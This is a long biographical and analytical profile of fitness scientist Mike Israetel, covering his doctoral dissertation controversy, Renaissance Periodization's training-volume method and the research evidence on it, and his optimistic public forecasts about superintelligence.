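# Mike Israetel: sport scientist, fitness entrepreneur and commentator on superintelligence

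## Education, doctorate and university teaching

Mike Israetel is a sport scientist, competitive bodybuilder and entrepreneur who became famous on YouTube, as "Dr. Mike", for teaching people how to build muscle. His three degrees are all in exercise science, including a doctorate in sport physiology, the study of how the body responds and adapts to athletic training and competition. He co-founded the fitness company Renaissance Periodization (RP). Since 2023 he has also spoken publicly about artificial intelligence. He predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, will arrive soon and will almost certainly be good for people.

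### From Moscow to Tennessee

Israetel's family left Moscow for the United States in 1991, when he was seven, to "escape communism as fast as possible", as he told the strength coach Mark Rippetoe in *A Visit with Mike Israetel* (2020). He grew up in Oak Park, Michigan, near Detroit, and studied movement science at the University of Michigan. In a long interview with the physician Peter Attia, summarised in show notes on the website Peter Attia MD, he said the university taught him anatomy and physiology well but almost nothing about sport. The courses dealt with chronic disease and clinical work, and he remembered perhaps two bullet points on resistance training in any one class. After wrestling in high school without distinction, he took up powerlifting, in which competitors add together their best squat, bench press and deadlift, and he started the Michigan Powerlifting Club.

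He then took a master's degree in strength and conditioning at Appalachian State University in North Carolina, under Travis Triplett and Jeff McBride. He told Attia that exercise scientists seldom go straight from a first degree to a doctorate, because undergraduate courses are too general to prepare them for one. Before studying further, he spent a year as a personal trainer at a private studio in Manhattan alongside Nick Shaw, now RP's chief executive. His clients included chief technology officers of large companies, and the experience convinced him that he didn't know enough.

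Israetel enrolled at East Tennessee State University (ETSU) to study under Michael Stone, a sport scientist who had lifted and coached for years. Stone had left Appalachian State a year or two before Israetel arrived there. Israetel told Rippetoe that on the first day at ETSU, Stone warned the new doctoral students that anyone interested in public health, adult fitness or injury prevention had come to the wrong place, and that the programme existed to make good athletes as good as possible. Israetel was delighted. He spent three years there, doing research and working with teams as a strength and conditioning coach, and told Attia that he probably learned more in that time than in all his earlier schooling. RP also began while he was a doctoral student.

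### Teaching, leaving, and teaching again

After ETSU he taught at the University of Central Missouri and then at Temple University in Philadelphia, where he worked in the School of Public Health. *Mike Israetel, PhD*, a biography from the National Strength and Conditioning Association, lists his Temple courses as Nutrition for Public Health, Advanced Sports Nutrition and Exercise, and Nutrition and Behavior. It also mentions consulting on sports nutrition for the US Olympic Training Site in Johnson City, Tennessee, where ETSU is located. RP Strength's own biography, *Dr. Michael Israetel*, describes his teaching across all three universities more broadly, as nutrition, strength and hypertrophy (growth in muscle size). It calls him a former professor at each but gives no ranks or years.

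He left Temple because RP had so much work for him that, he told Peter Attia, he was more productive when he wasn't teaching. He later taught at Lehman College in New York, in a master's programme under his friend Brad Schoenfeld, a leading researcher on muscle growth. He was teaching there when he spoke to Rippetoe in September 2020, and Sigma Nutrition's podcast guest biography, *Mike Israetel, PhD*, also dates from his time in the programme. He has since left Lehman, again to work full time in private industry.

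Israetel has described his Lehman course, which covered the design of advanced strength programmes. He handed out very few templates. He taught principles such as specificity, overload and fatigue management, then told the students to build a programme themselves. He asked them why they had chosen five repetitions and not six, or what would happen if a lifter who squats once a week did it twice. He would accept either that twice is fine if the weekly load stays reasonable or that it wears out connective tissue over time, but it bothered him when a student had no answer at all.

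Israetel has criticised both teaching and research in his own discipline. He told Rippetoe that undergraduates in exercise science learn to lift weights "zero times" and that some then graduate believing they can coach. He also criticised quick coaching certificates, which he thinks teach one way of programming without explaining the reasons for it. He objected to researchers who barely train, test untrained undergraduates and apply the results to experienced lifters. On this view, a good coach needs both a knowledge of physiology and years of lifting experience.

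### The 2013 dissertation

For his doctorate, Israetel wrote *The Interrelationships of Fitness Characteristics in Division 1 Athletes* (2013). Stone chaired his committee, which also included Satoshi Mizuguchi, Hugh Lamont and Michael Ramsey. Israetel wrote in the abstract that earlier research had linked several physical qualities individually to athletic performance, but that how these qualities relate to one another was "less clear". He analysed the strength, power, vertical jump height, short-sprint speed, muscularity and body fat percentage of 80 athletes from four sports in Division I, the top tier of American college sport. He used test results from a continuous athlete monitoring programme and did not run an experiment.

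He reported that strength was closely related to muscularity, and that lean body mass (everything in the body except fat) was among the most important "determinants" of strength. He also reported that athletes who produced more force and power for their body mass tended to jump considerably higher and sprint much faster. Leaner athletes, he found, outperformed less lean ones on almost every measure, above all in relative strength and power, jumping and sprinting.

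These findings are unsurprising, but the word "determinants" implies causation, which the data can't establish. A correlation shows that two measurements vary together across a group of people. It doesn't show whether changing one would change the other, because something else may affect both. Athletes who have trained longer may be both stronger and leaner, for example, and those in one sport may sprint faster than those in another because coaches recruited them for speed. To test whether losing fat makes an athlete faster, a researcher would have to put some athletes on a fat-loss programme, leave comparable athletes alone, and time both groups before and after.

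Part of the third finding also follows from arithmetic. Suppose strength depends only on lean mass, at k units of force per kilogram, and fat makes up a fraction b of body mass. Strength per kilogram of body mass is then k(1 − b). This is 0.9k for an athlete with 10% body fat and 0.75k for one with 25%, so the leaner athlete is 20% stronger per kilogram of body mass, even though their muscle is equally good. This advantage helps someone who has to lift their body off the ground, but dieting won't necessarily produce it, since a diet can reduce muscle as well as fat.

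### The dispute of autumn 2025

The dissertation attracted little notice for twelve years, until Solomon Nelson released a 70-minute video about it, *Mike Israetel's PhD: The Biggest Academic Sham in Fitness?*, on 30 September 2025. *The Full Story of Mike Israetel's PhD Controversy*, written by a fitness coach for Bodybuilding Meal Plan, describes Nelson as a law student. The video passed a million views in four days, according to *Dr. Mike Claims Widely Criticised PhD Was Not the Final Draft* on Calfkicker, a fitness site openly hostile to Israetel. Most of the dated details about what happened next also come from Calfkicker, which backs some of them with screenshots.

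GoTranscript's *What a PhD Thesis Critique Reveals About Rigor* preserves long clips of Nelson's argument. It is the transcript of a video in which a Professor Stuckler, who sells coaching to doctoral students, responds to him point by point. Nelson applied the standards of the University of Melbourne, where he had studied. A thesis there must show command of the field and its methods, make an original contribution, communicate clearly and be careful work throughout. He argued that Israetel's thesis would have failed or been sent back for major revision "at any high ranking university".

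Nelson's three main charges were that the dissertation contained hundreds of errors of grammar, typing, formatting and citation, that some of its statistics were impossible, and that its findings added little or nothing to what sport scientists already knew. He also objected that the methods sections of chapters four and five nearly duplicated the one in chapter three, typos included, and, according to Bodybuilding Meal Plan, that Israetel had misreported what some of his sources found. Nelson presented these criticisms alongside clips of Israetel claiming an IQ above 160 and saying he was smarter than almost every other coach. The Bodybuilding Meal Plan coach found the academic case largely convincing but thought the personal attack weakened it.

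The first person to defend Israetel was his friend Milo Wolf, who has a PhD in sports science. According to Calfkicker, Wolf messaged Nelson two days after the video to ask for the dissertation. Nelson declined, citing copyright. Wolf then asked whether Nelson had checked with Israetel that it was the final version, and Nelson replied that he had taken it from ETSU's official repository. On 4 October Wolf published a 38-minute reply, *Solomon Nelson: Worst of the Fitness Industry*, in which he mainly argued that Nelson had reviewed an earlier draft. Wolf said he had a much later version with more than 1,500 edits from the university, a corrected department name and none of the impossible figures.

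Israetel appeared in that video and supported the claim. He supposed he had "technically" sent the graduate school the wrong draft. He had not watched Nelson's critique. He rated his doctorate "mediocre at best", but considered it a pass and well within the normal range. He described the dissertation as more collaborative than people assume and credited Stone with a good deal of the literature review.

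Israetel dropped this defence after two days, writing in a public post on 6 October that the dissertation Nelson had examined "was indeed the correct document". He blamed the statistical errors on clerical mistakes, a misplaced negative sign and a misalignment when he pasted tables, and said a corrected version would go into the archive. Wolf told his viewers that some of his criticisms no longer held and that he would cut them from the video.

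Later the same day Israetel posted a longer account that changed the story again. Calfkicker's *Mike Israetel admits PhD draft that was destroyed was in fact the final version* quotes it at length. Israetel wrote that he had sent Wolf several files without comparing them or knowing which was final, and he called this "100% on me". The file Wolf used was older than the one Nelson had read. Stone had since sent Israetel what appeared to be the text the committee reviewed in 2013, which led him to conclude that the file in the university's portal was the wrong one after all and that he had uploaded it by mistake.

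The two posts contradict each other on whether the archived file was the "correct" one. They agree that Nelson read the official copy, which matters most for judging him, and his criticisms of that text stand on either account. If the second post is right, it changes how many of the problems the examiners saw, but only ETSU or the committee could confirm that. Israetel's public certainty in Wolf's video, two days before he said he hadn't known which file was which, doesn't help his credibility here.

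Calfkicker has gone further and suggested that someone doctored the file Wolf presented. Calfkicker's *Mike Israetel allegedly Got CAUGHT Editing His PhD* reports that the file's listed owner was a marketing agency and that it combined editable text with scanned signature pages. Calfkicker's earlier account describes a comment, briefly visible in Wolf's video, bearing ETSU's name and dated 3 October 2025. These are allegations, and the evidence for them is thin. The owner of a shared file is often just whoever uploaded it, and the name on a comment comes from the word processor's settings. The date is harder to dismiss, since it would mean that somebody was working on the document in the week of the defence, but it doesn't show who that was or whether they changed the text or only marked it up. Calfkicker also gives the file's title-page date as March 2013, five months before the archived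 version. That agrees with Israetel's later statement that the file was an older draft, but doesn't explain why an older draft would be cleaner.

### Errors in the text and the question of merit

Anyone with the dissertation can check some of Nelson's charges, including those about language errors, citation errors and typos repeated from chapter to chapter. Stuckler, who was sympathetic to Israetel on other points, called the uncorrected grammar a "big rookie mistake". Israetel has conceded that the dissertation had plenty of errors, and one of the files he later shared was a 2025 draft with corrections prompted by Nelson's video.

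A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. Nelson pointed to tables comparing the 20 best jumpers with the 20 worst, in which the worst had average body masses of 73.9 and 75.3 kilograms. According to Calfkicker's *Lifting coach claims Mike Israetel never should've been given his PHD*, Nelson argued that some of the dissertation's standard deviations were so large that athletes would need negative ages or absurd bodies. A huge standard deviation doesn't require any value to be negative, because one enormous value can also produce it, but real athletes' ages and weights have both lower and upper limits. If 20 people average 73.9 kilograms and all weigh between 45 and 150, the standard deviation cannot exceed about 48 kilograms, and it could approach that only if nearly everyone weighed close to 45 or 150. Stuckler guessed that the cause was outliers or a typing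 error. Israetel blamed a badly pasted table, and so accepted that the printed figures were wrong.

A dropped minus sign also matters because it reverses the direction of a correlation, so a table can imply that fatter athletes jump higher. If Israetel made these errors while copying results into the document, as he maintains, the three findings could be unaffected. Checking that would require the original measurements. The charge that he misreported his sources is more serious, and testing it requires checking each cited paper.

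Nelson's case is weaker on whether the work deserved a doctorate, which is a matter of judgement. He treated Israetel's remarks that his results agreed with earlier studies as admissions that he had found nothing new. Stuckler replied, in the video transcribed by GoTranscript, that researchers routinely report such agreement and should. Confirming a known relationship in a new population can be a legitimate doctoral contribution. Stuckler compared this to repeating American research on tobacco and heart disease in India, and compared the doctorate to a driving licence, which certifies competence rather than brilliance. He also defended the near-identical methods sections, since a thesis made up of separate papers on the same athletes will describe the same procedures each time.

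Stuckler had not read the whole thesis, though, and didn't know its literature, so his defence shows only that a study of this type can earn a PhD. He declined to say whether this one should have. He also did not answer Nelson's complaint that the literature review lists past findings without weighing them, which is probably Nelson's strongest point about merit. The fairest reading may be that the design was ordinary for a doctorate and the execution was well below what a committee should accept in a final copy. If the archived text is the one the committee approved, it shares responsibility for that.

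ETSU has published no known finding against Israetel or the dissertation. Calfkicker relayed reports that university officials had threatened legal action and opened an inquiry into how the disputed version reached the archive, but it named no source and acknowledged that the university had made no public statement. The repository still lists the degree as awarded in August 2013. Only people with an ETSU login can still access the text there, and according to a notice, access is "restricted at the author's request". The abstract remains public there and on ProQuest, a commercial database. Grand Central, the publisher of Israetel's *The Aesthetic Revolution* (2026), still advertises its author as a "PhD in Sports Physiology".

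## Renaissance Periodization: the training method, the books and the video channel

Israetel was one of many people with doctorates at Renaissance Periodization. In November 2018 Nick Shaw, the chief executive, told the business blogger Sramana Mitra that 20 of the company's 25 or so coaches had PhDs, seven were registered dietitians and one was a family physician. Mitra (2018) titled the series of posts *Bootstrapping a Virtual Company to 5 Million Plus*, presumably meaning dollars of revenue.

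Shaw and Israetel met in a college weight room in Michigan, according to Spin's *Fit For Purpose*, and trained together there before their year as personal trainers in Manhattan. They started RP as a small coaching business while Israetel was at ETSU, so by 2013 at the latest. By 2018 it had three tiers, which Shaw described to Mitra. Customers happy to plan for themselves could buy e-books for about $20. Those who wanted a finished plan bought a template, entered a few details and followed it. The third tier was one-to-one coaching by subscription.

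Most of the business came from the templates, which, unlike coaching, could serve any number of customers. The coaches were also studying or teaching at universities, and each looked after 40 to 50 clients on average, so together they could handle perhaps 1,000 to 1,300 people. Apps have the same advantage as templates, and RP now sells two, the RP Diet Coach App and the RP Hypertrophy App. RP Strength credits Israetel as head designer of both.

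RP Strength's company profile *Nick Shaw* lists Shaw as founder and CEO, while Israetel is cofounder and chief content officer. Shaw, a former competitive bodybuilder, runs the business. Israetel designs much of what it sells and presents it to the public.

### The volume landmarks

Periodization means dividing training into planned phases. In RP's version, the basic unit is the week. Several weeks make a mesocycle, and up to four mesocycles with the same aim make a block. A muscle-gain block might be three mesocycles of six weeks each. Within each mesocycle, the training gets harder until the lifter can no longer recover from it. The lifter then takes a deload, an easier week that lets fatigue fade. Very advanced lifters may need a deload after three or four weeks, whereas beginners can sometimes train for twelve weeks before needing one.

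The main increase is in training volume, which RP counts as hard sets per muscle per week. To count, a set must use 30 to 85% of the most weight the lifter can lift once, last 5 to 30 repetitions, and end no more than four repetitions short of failure. RP Strength's *Training Volume Landmarks for Muscle Growth* names four levels of weekly volume. The chest figures below come from Israetel's *Complete Chest Training Guide* and apply to people who have trained seriously for three to seven years.

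| Landmark | Meaning | Chest sets per week |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance volume (MV) | The least training that keeps existing muscle | 2–4 |
| Minimum effective volume (MEV) | The least that produces measurable growth | 4–6 |
| Maximum adaptive volume (MAV) | The average volume likely to give the best long-term growth | 6–16 |
| Maximum recoverable volume (MRV) | The most a lifter can do regularly and still barely recover from | 16–24 |

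These figures assume the lifter is training the whole body. Someone who cuts back on other muscles to concentrate on the chest can recover from more sets, perhaps 24 to 32 or beyond.

RP uses the term "maximum adaptive volume" in different ways. The chest guide describes it as an average over time, while the general article describes it as the whole range between the minimum and the maximum, which the lifter moves through week by week. RP Strength's *Chest*, an undated help page, applies the term to a single session and calls the figure "still speculative".

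Israetel describes the numbers as averages from RP's clients and the staff's own training, and tells readers to treat them as starting points. To find a personal minimum, a lifter scores each session from 0 to 2 on three things: the pump (the swollen feeling in a muscle after hard sets), how hard the muscle worked, and how sore it became. A total of 2 to 4 suggests the volume is about right for starting a mesocycle.

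### A mesocycle for the chest

The chest guide has no weekly schedule for adding sets, but RP's general example adds two sets each week, and that rate fits the chest figures. An intermediate lifter could start at 6 sets, the top of the minimum effective range, and reach 16, the bottom of the maximum recoverable range, in week six. In week seven, the deload, the lifter would drop to maintenance volume, about 4 sets.

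Israetel's sample week contains 16 chest sets, so it can serve as the peak. On Monday the lifter does three sets each of flat and incline barbell presses, using heavy weights for 5 to 10 repetitions per set. Wednesday has three sets each of incline dumbbell presses and dumbbell flyes, with 10 to 20 repetitions per set. Friday has two sets each of cable flyes and weighted push-ups, with 20 to 30.

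The sets also get harder. The lifter begins the mesocycle by stopping three or four repetitions short of failure and ends it at failure, or one repetition short on lifts where the bar could fall on them. The repetitions stay the same and the weight goes up. Israetel's example is a lifter who did 10 repetitions with 100 pounds and could have done two more. The next week they might try 105 pounds, again for 10, and expect to have one left.

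RP has lifters decide whether to add sets by rating their soreness and performance from 1 to 4 each week. Those who had no soreness and easily beat their targets add two or three sets. Those who recovered in good time and hit their targets add only one, so a lifter who starts at 6 sets would reach 11 in week six, rather than the 16 reached by adding two a week. Lifters who are struggling keep the same number of sets, and those who can't match the previous week's performance take a lighter session or a deload. The Hypertrophy App makes adjustments of this kind for its users.

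### How many sets?

The best recent evidence comes from *The Resistance Training Dose-Response* (Pelland, Remmert and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 67 studies of 2,058 people. *Sports Medicine* published the final version in 2026 with the same main conclusions, but the figures here are from the 2024 version. The analysis of muscle growth used 35 of the studies, with 1,032 participants, and compared groups who trained with similar weights and effort but did different numbers of weekly sets or sessions.

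Muscle growth rose with the number of weekly sets, but with diminishing returns. At around 12 weekly sets, one more set was associated with about 0.24 percentage points more growth in muscle size over a whole programme (plausible range 0.15 to 0.33). Four weekly sets were enough for a study to detect growth reliably. Another detectable increase took about six more sets, and in the range of 19 to 29 weekly sets it took almost eleven more.

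This supports the lower half of RP's scheme quite well. Its minimum of 4 to 6 sets for the chest and its general advice that people who want more muscle should usually do more than the minimum are both close to what Pelland and colleagues found. The match is weaker for smaller muscles that help in other exercises. RP counts only direct work, and says it has already lowered its triceps figures, for instance, to allow for pressing. Pelland and colleagues got better predictions by counting each indirect set as half a set. RP's shortcut may work for a typical programme, but it will mislead someone who does an unusual amount of pressing.

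RP defines the maximum as the volume beyond which results get worse. Pelland and colleagues found no such downturn, but they didn't rule one out, because few studies go beyond about 25 sets. The average programme also lasted only ten weeks, and anyone who got hurt or gave up would be missing from the final measurements. Some amount of training must be too much, but the idea that it starts at 16 to 24 sets for the chest rests on coaching judgement.

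### Should the sets go up every week?

*Mesocycle progression in hypertrophy* (2020), published in the *Strength and Conditioning Journal*, presents Israetel's case for weekly increases. Three of its four authors worked for RP and the fourth had founded a training app, so all had a commercial interest in the subject. The Japanese edition of the full article, by Israetel, Feather and colleagues (2021), explains the reasoning. A lifter can recover from only a limited amount of training, so adding weight quickly leaves less room for adding sets. Studies had linked more sets to more growth, but had not shown that heavier weights produce more growth, at least between roughly 30 and 90% of a lifter's maximum. The article therefore recommends progressing mainly by adding sets. Its example goes from 10 to 20 weekly sets per muscle, in steps of two, with small additions of weight.

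The article presents the idea only as a hypothesis and notes that no one had directly compared the two kinds of progression. It also warns that the studies dealt with average volume across a programme, not changes during it.

That last point is the main weakness of the argument, and three coaches and researchers, Brian Minor, Eric Helms and Jacob Schepis, raised it in a letter to the journal in October 2020. Calfkicker's *New Holes Poked In Dr Mike Israetel's Science Based Lifting Movement* quotes both the letter and the reply. The critics argued that lifters should add work in response to progress, not because another week has passed. They saw no reason to think the most work a person can recover from is related to the amount that builds the most muscle, and they worried that doubling the sets within weeks could cause injuries. They preferred to start at about 8 to 12 sets and add weight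 as performance improves. Israetel replied that he had never claimed the maximum recoverable volume was optimal and that it was probably too high for the long term. He also called the weekly increase a simplified example and the model speculative.

The chest mesocycle above averages 11 sets over its six hard weeks. Suppose growth in any week is proportional to the square root of that week's sets, a simple way to represent diminishing returns. The six square roots average 3.27, while the square root of 11 is 3.32, so increasing sets from week to week would produce about 1% less growth than doing 11 sets every week. The difference is too small to notice, but it means the dose-response curve gives no reason to increase sets gradually rather than keep them constant.

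Israetel's case also depends on a fixed number of sets becoming a weaker stimulus within weeks. He and three RP colleagues argued for this in June 2020, replying to Helms and Minor before the letter appeared. *In Defense of Set Increases Within the Hypertrophy Mesocycle* points out that lifters quickly get fitter and less sore, so a workout that was exhausting after a deload can feel easy a few sessions later. They therefore favored starting with few sets, to avoid needless damage, and adding more to use the new capacity. They answered the objection that the studies compare different people on different volumes by noting that testosterone research does the same, yet nobody doubts that a larger dose builds more muscle. But that comparison only supports using a larger dose, not raising it each week. The point about recovery is better, though less soreness doesn't necessarily mean less growth.

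Researchers have since run trials in which some people added sets and others didn't. The first, *Effects of Different Weekly Set Progressions on Muscular Adaptations in Trained Males* (2023), had 31 men with about five years' experience train their legs for 12 weeks. One group stayed at 22 weekly sets. The others added four or six sets every two weeks, so the group adding six must have finished at 52. The men who added sets gained more strength in the squat. Their thighs did not grow measurably more, but the results were close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a small benefit remains possible.

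*Does increasing the resistance-training volume lead to greater gains?* (Enes, Correa and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trial with 30 women. Those who added four sets every two weeks gained more than those who kept their sets constant on one measure of thigh muscle, but not on another. In *Training volume increases or maintenance based on previous volume*, by Barsuhn, Wadhi and colleagues, trained men either kept their usual number of sets or raised it once, by 30 or 60%. After eight weeks the researchers found no difference in muscle size between the groups, but only 29 of the 55 men finished, and the researchers' simulations suggested they would have needed about 300 to detect a difference in thigh thickness.

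This evidence doesn't settle the argument, because the groups that added sets every two weeks also did more sets overall, and any advantage could have come from the higher total. They also started at 22 sets, far above the low starting point that RP recommends. A fair test would recruit many more people and give two groups the same average number of sets, with one climbing from a low start and the other staying level. Adding sets each week is a reasonable way to organise training, but nobody has yet shown that it builds more muscle. The 52-set group's results raise doubts about RP's ceilings, since those men were still getting stronger, but they were following a leg programme and RP's figures assume whole-body training.

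The evidence for the deload is thin too. Israetel co-authored a trial by Coleman, Burke and colleagues (2024), *Gaining more from doing less?*, in which 39 young men and women followed a nine-week high-volume program and one group took a complete week off in the middle. According to a later survey article, *Deloading Practices in Strength and Physique Sports*, the group that rested gained less leg strength but just as much muscle, with one week less training. Rest did not make the muscles respond better afterwards, which some coaches had hoped it would. RP's deload includes some training, which might preserve strength better than a complete break.

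### Lyle McDonald's complaint

Lyle McDonald, a veteran fitness writer, accuses Israetel of changing his advice on training volume without admitting it. Calfkicker's *Mike Israetel called out for contradictory advice he's given on RP Strength* reports McDonald's main example, old RP charts with as many as 36 weekly sets for the abdominals. Another hostile piece, Calfkicker's *When a fitness expert destroyed Mike Israetel's fitness advice*, adds that Israetel answered earlier criticism with personal attacks and later quietly lowered his recommendations. Israetel has published no known reply to the charge of inconsistency.

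RP's own pages give it some support. The help page on the chest puts the maximum recoverable volume at about 20 sets for someone who trains the chest twice a week and as high as 35 for five or six times a week. The *Complete Chest Training Guide* gives 16 to 24, and reserves higher numbers for people who prioritise the chest. Neither page explains the difference. The 36 sets may have been a ceiling and not a target, but that is only a partial defence, because the method leads people up towards the ceiling at the end of every mesocycle. Lowering the numbers as evidence comes in would be sensible, but a customer who followed the old ones would want to know why they had changed.

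### The books

Israetel has co-written several books and e-books for RP's audience. One short e-book, *How Much Should I Train?* (2017), written with James Hoffmann, is about the landmarks. The 2020 journal article cites it for the idea of a maximum recoverable volume.

*The Renaissance Diet 2.0* teaches people to plan a diet by starting with what matters most. Total calories come first, followed by the amounts of protein, carbohydrate and fat. Meal timing, food choice and supplements matter much less. The book applies this order to losing fat, gaining muscle and maintaining weight.

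*Scientific Principles of Strength Training* does something similar for powerlifting. It ranks the principles behind a programme, starting with specificity (practising what you want to improve) and overload (training hard enough to force the body to adapt), then others such as managing fatigue and adjusting for individual differences. Israetel taught in much the same way at Lehman. *Scientific Principles of Hypertrophy Training* applies the approach to muscle growth and is the fullest account of the method described above, including the landmarks, choice of exercises and planning over several months.

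*The Aesthetic Revolution*, a 304-page defence of vanity published on 23 June 2026, is Israetel's first book for a big general publisher. It is aimed at readers who may not know training terms such as "mesocycle". According to the publisher's description, Israetel argues that most people go to the gym to look good, that this isn't shallow, and that wanting to look better builds discipline and confidence. He rejects the common advice that change has to begin in the mind. He argues that readers should change their bodies first, with a plan that takes as little time as possible, and that self-respect will follow.

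The claim about motivation is plausible, because someone who wants visible muscle has a reason to keep training when better blood pressure feels remote. People who train for their looks probably vary a good deal in whether they end up happier with their appearance, since a person can get leaner and more muscular and still dislike what they see.

### The YouTube channel

Most people know Israetel from YouTube rather than the books. RP has posted regularly on its channel since 2020, and RP Strength calls him the face of it. RP's written guides link each exercise to a demonstration video on the channel, and its help pages send readers there with their questions.

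In the channel's best-known format, Israetel watches film of a celebrity's workout and critiques the choice of exercises, the technique and the plan. In his written advice on chest training, he says a barbell should touch the chest on every repetition, dumbbells should go deeper, and the lifter should control the weight on the way down. He thinks people who cut the movement short to lift more weight get less muscle growth and put more strain on their joints.

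Critiquing celebrity workout videos is a good way to teach, because viewers can see a mistake and immediately hear why it matters. But the videos are poor evidence of how a celebrity got into shape, since a few minutes filmed for publicity may bear little relation to months of training, and the footage leaves out diet, genetics and any drug use. Israetel discusses subjects outside fitness on a second channel, Making Progress.

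## How he came to comment on AI, and his forecasts

Israetel launched Making Progress in 2023 to talk about politics and philosophy, and AI was one of many subjects. *Mike Israetel*, Joshua Citarella's notes to an episode of the podcast Doomscroll, also lists religion, the military and trolley problems, which are thought experiments about sacrificing one person to save several. On the podcast, Israetel discussed growing up in the crumbling Soviet Union and what Citarella calls a "life-changing encounter with libertarian philosophy", which favours free markets and very little government. Citarella, who expects social democracy to win such arguments eventually, challenged him on tariffs.

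### From drugs to superintelligence

Medicine features heavily in his interviews about AI. In *Dr. Mike Israetel on Miracle Drugs, the Aesthetic Revolution, Living to 200*, the technology investor Joe Lonsdale asks why Israetel is "obsessed" with AI, then moves on to its misuse, anti-ageing technology and prosthetics. The podcast directory Podm8 dates the interview to 14 March 2025. Israetel told Lonsdale that living to 200 is less far-fetched than people think, and that an "aesthetic revolution" would change the world for the better from the 2030s. He titled his 2026 book with nearly the same phrase.

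He also spent about 25 minutes of his long conversation with Attia on the future. According to the show notes on Peter Attia MD, they discussed whether AI could reverse ageing and speed up drug development, what robots would do to human work, and whether reality might be a simulation. Israetel covered similar ground with Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur known for trying to slow his own ageing. Summify's *The Future of Fitness*, an automated summary of that interview, reports that he saw appetite-reducing drugs such as Ozempic as the start of a revolution in biotechnology and expected drugs that build muscle without acting like male hormones to follow. Ozempic shows how much one good drug can change, but because it came out of decades of conventional laboratory research, it is little evidence of how quickly AI will find the next.

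### The debates

His first long argument about whether AI will kill everyone came on 8 May 2025. Shapira (2025), in *Mike Israetel vs. Liron Shapira*, says that Israetel offered to debate him. Liron Shapira hosts the podcast Doom Debates and thinks people will probably lose control of superintelligent AI. He introduced Israetel as a "low-P(doom) AI futurist", meaning someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. A discussion with the AI commentator Wes Roth followed on 30 June, which Dylan Curious, in *Dylan Curious & Wes Roth Podcast*, lists as "Why ASI Will Outthink Humanity". (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence.)

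On 24 December 2025 he appeared on a more technical show, Machine Learning Street Talk. The episode, *I Desperately Want To Live In The Matrix* (2025), runs for nearly three hours and also features Jared Feather, a bodybuilder and exercise physiologist who has written with Israetel about training. They argued about whether AI understands anything, whether it really reasons, and whether it can keep learning after its training ends. Israetel returned to Doom Debates in May 2026 for another two hours. He still distrusted rulers, and told Shapira (2026), in *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate*, that he worried more about people controlling a superintelligence than about one controlling itself.

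Israetel calls himself a "dilettante" in AI, according to Machine Learning Street Talk, whose hosts present him as an interesting outsider. Shapira said in 2026 that his first debate with Israetel was still his most popular episode. That is probably partly because of Israetel's fitness audience, which Calfkicker's *BJJ black belt and fitness expert says he cried* puts at over 3 million YouTube subscribers.

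He is more enthusiastic about AI than even most optimists. Calfkicker quotes him as saying that modern AI is "US building God in the literal sense". He told Shapira that people should think less about how to instruct AI and more about how to let it guide them, and that those who refuse its advice will fall behind like people who didn't buy an iPhone until 2013.

He also believes that ChatGPT is conscious. He defines consciousness as self-awareness, which comes in degrees, from none in an atom to a great deal in an experienced Buddhist monk. His evidence is that recent versions of ChatGPT can explain well what a language model is, while an early version, trained when little had been written online about such models, could not. But a system trained on newer text would improve in the same way whether or not it was aware of anything. His definition also leaves out feeling, so someone can accept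 that ChatGPT describes itself accurately and still doubt that it can suffer.

At the start of the second Doom Debates episode, Shapira showed Israetel his pull-ups, which he had spent a month improving with an AI that looked at pictures from his phone. Israetel liked the top of the movement but told him to lower himself much further. He couldn't say how much the AI had helped, since he hadn't seen where Shapira started. He thought AI still understood video far less well than text, and RP was not yet using AI much for training advice, which had to meet a "doctorate level standard". RP's staff had taken enthusiastically to Claude, Anthropic's AI, and he said they were getting ten times as much done. His own habits had barely changed, because AI couldn't yet sort his email or run his schedule.

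### The February 2026 forecast

In February 2026, Israetel wrote on X that superintelligence was likely to arrive that year and almost certain to arrive by the end of 2027. He defined it as AI that can do many important kinds of work people now do on computers, including in science, mathematics, engineering and biology, orders of magnitude faster than people can and at least about as well. He expected it to cause invention, and deep changes in industry and daily life, at rates "radically beyond our current base". He expected the surge in discoveries to become noticeable towards the end of 2026 and grow from there.

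Israetel calls this "narrow ASI", a much lower standard than the usual one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, according to Lockwood's page of such predictions. Israetel requires only "comparable" quality in "many" kinds of work. An AI that translated contracts only as well as a good translator, but a thousand times faster, would meet his standard for translation, even if it could do little else and so fell far short of Amodei's.

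He is less clear about whether the effects are part of the definition. In the post, he wrote that superintelligence "leads to" rapid invention, but in the debate with Shapira he said he defines superintelligence by its impact. The difference matters because AI could meet his standard for speed and quality well before it changed medicine much. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, two of them at a computer and eight in laboratories and clinical trials. An AI that does the computer work a thousand times faster cuts the total by about 20%, to just over eight years. It could save more time by choosing better candidates, so that fewer trials fail, but patients would still have to take the drug for long enough to show what it does.

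He told Shapira that by 2028, AI in data centres would be superintelligent "by almost every measure", which is closer to the usual meaning of the term. He expects progress in the physical world to take longer, because "atoms are harder than bits".

| When | What Israetel expects | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 (likely) or 2027 (almost certain) | Superintelligence by his own definition | Strong case in mathematics, less clear across all the fields he named |
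| Late 2026 | A noticeable flood of discoveries | Under way in mathematics |
| 2027 | Drugs that lengthen life, and a new understanding of microprocessors | Not yet due |
| 2028 | AI in data centres that is superintelligent by almost every measure | Not yet due |
| 2030 | Working robots in factories and homes | Not yet due |
| 2031–2036 at the earliest, perhaps nearer 2041 | AI that no longer depends on human industry | Not yet due |
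| 2040 | Many people living "in the cloud" as uploaded minds | Not yet due |

### The forecast so far

Mathematics has gone much as he predicted. In the May debate he pointed to the hundreds of problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and said mathematicians were spending days or weeks checking AI-generated proofs. The same month, OpenAI disproved an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture, a result Shapira discussed on his show. In September the research group Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark saturated. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the technology outlet QbitAI, reported that the declaration followed a score of 97.6% by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025.

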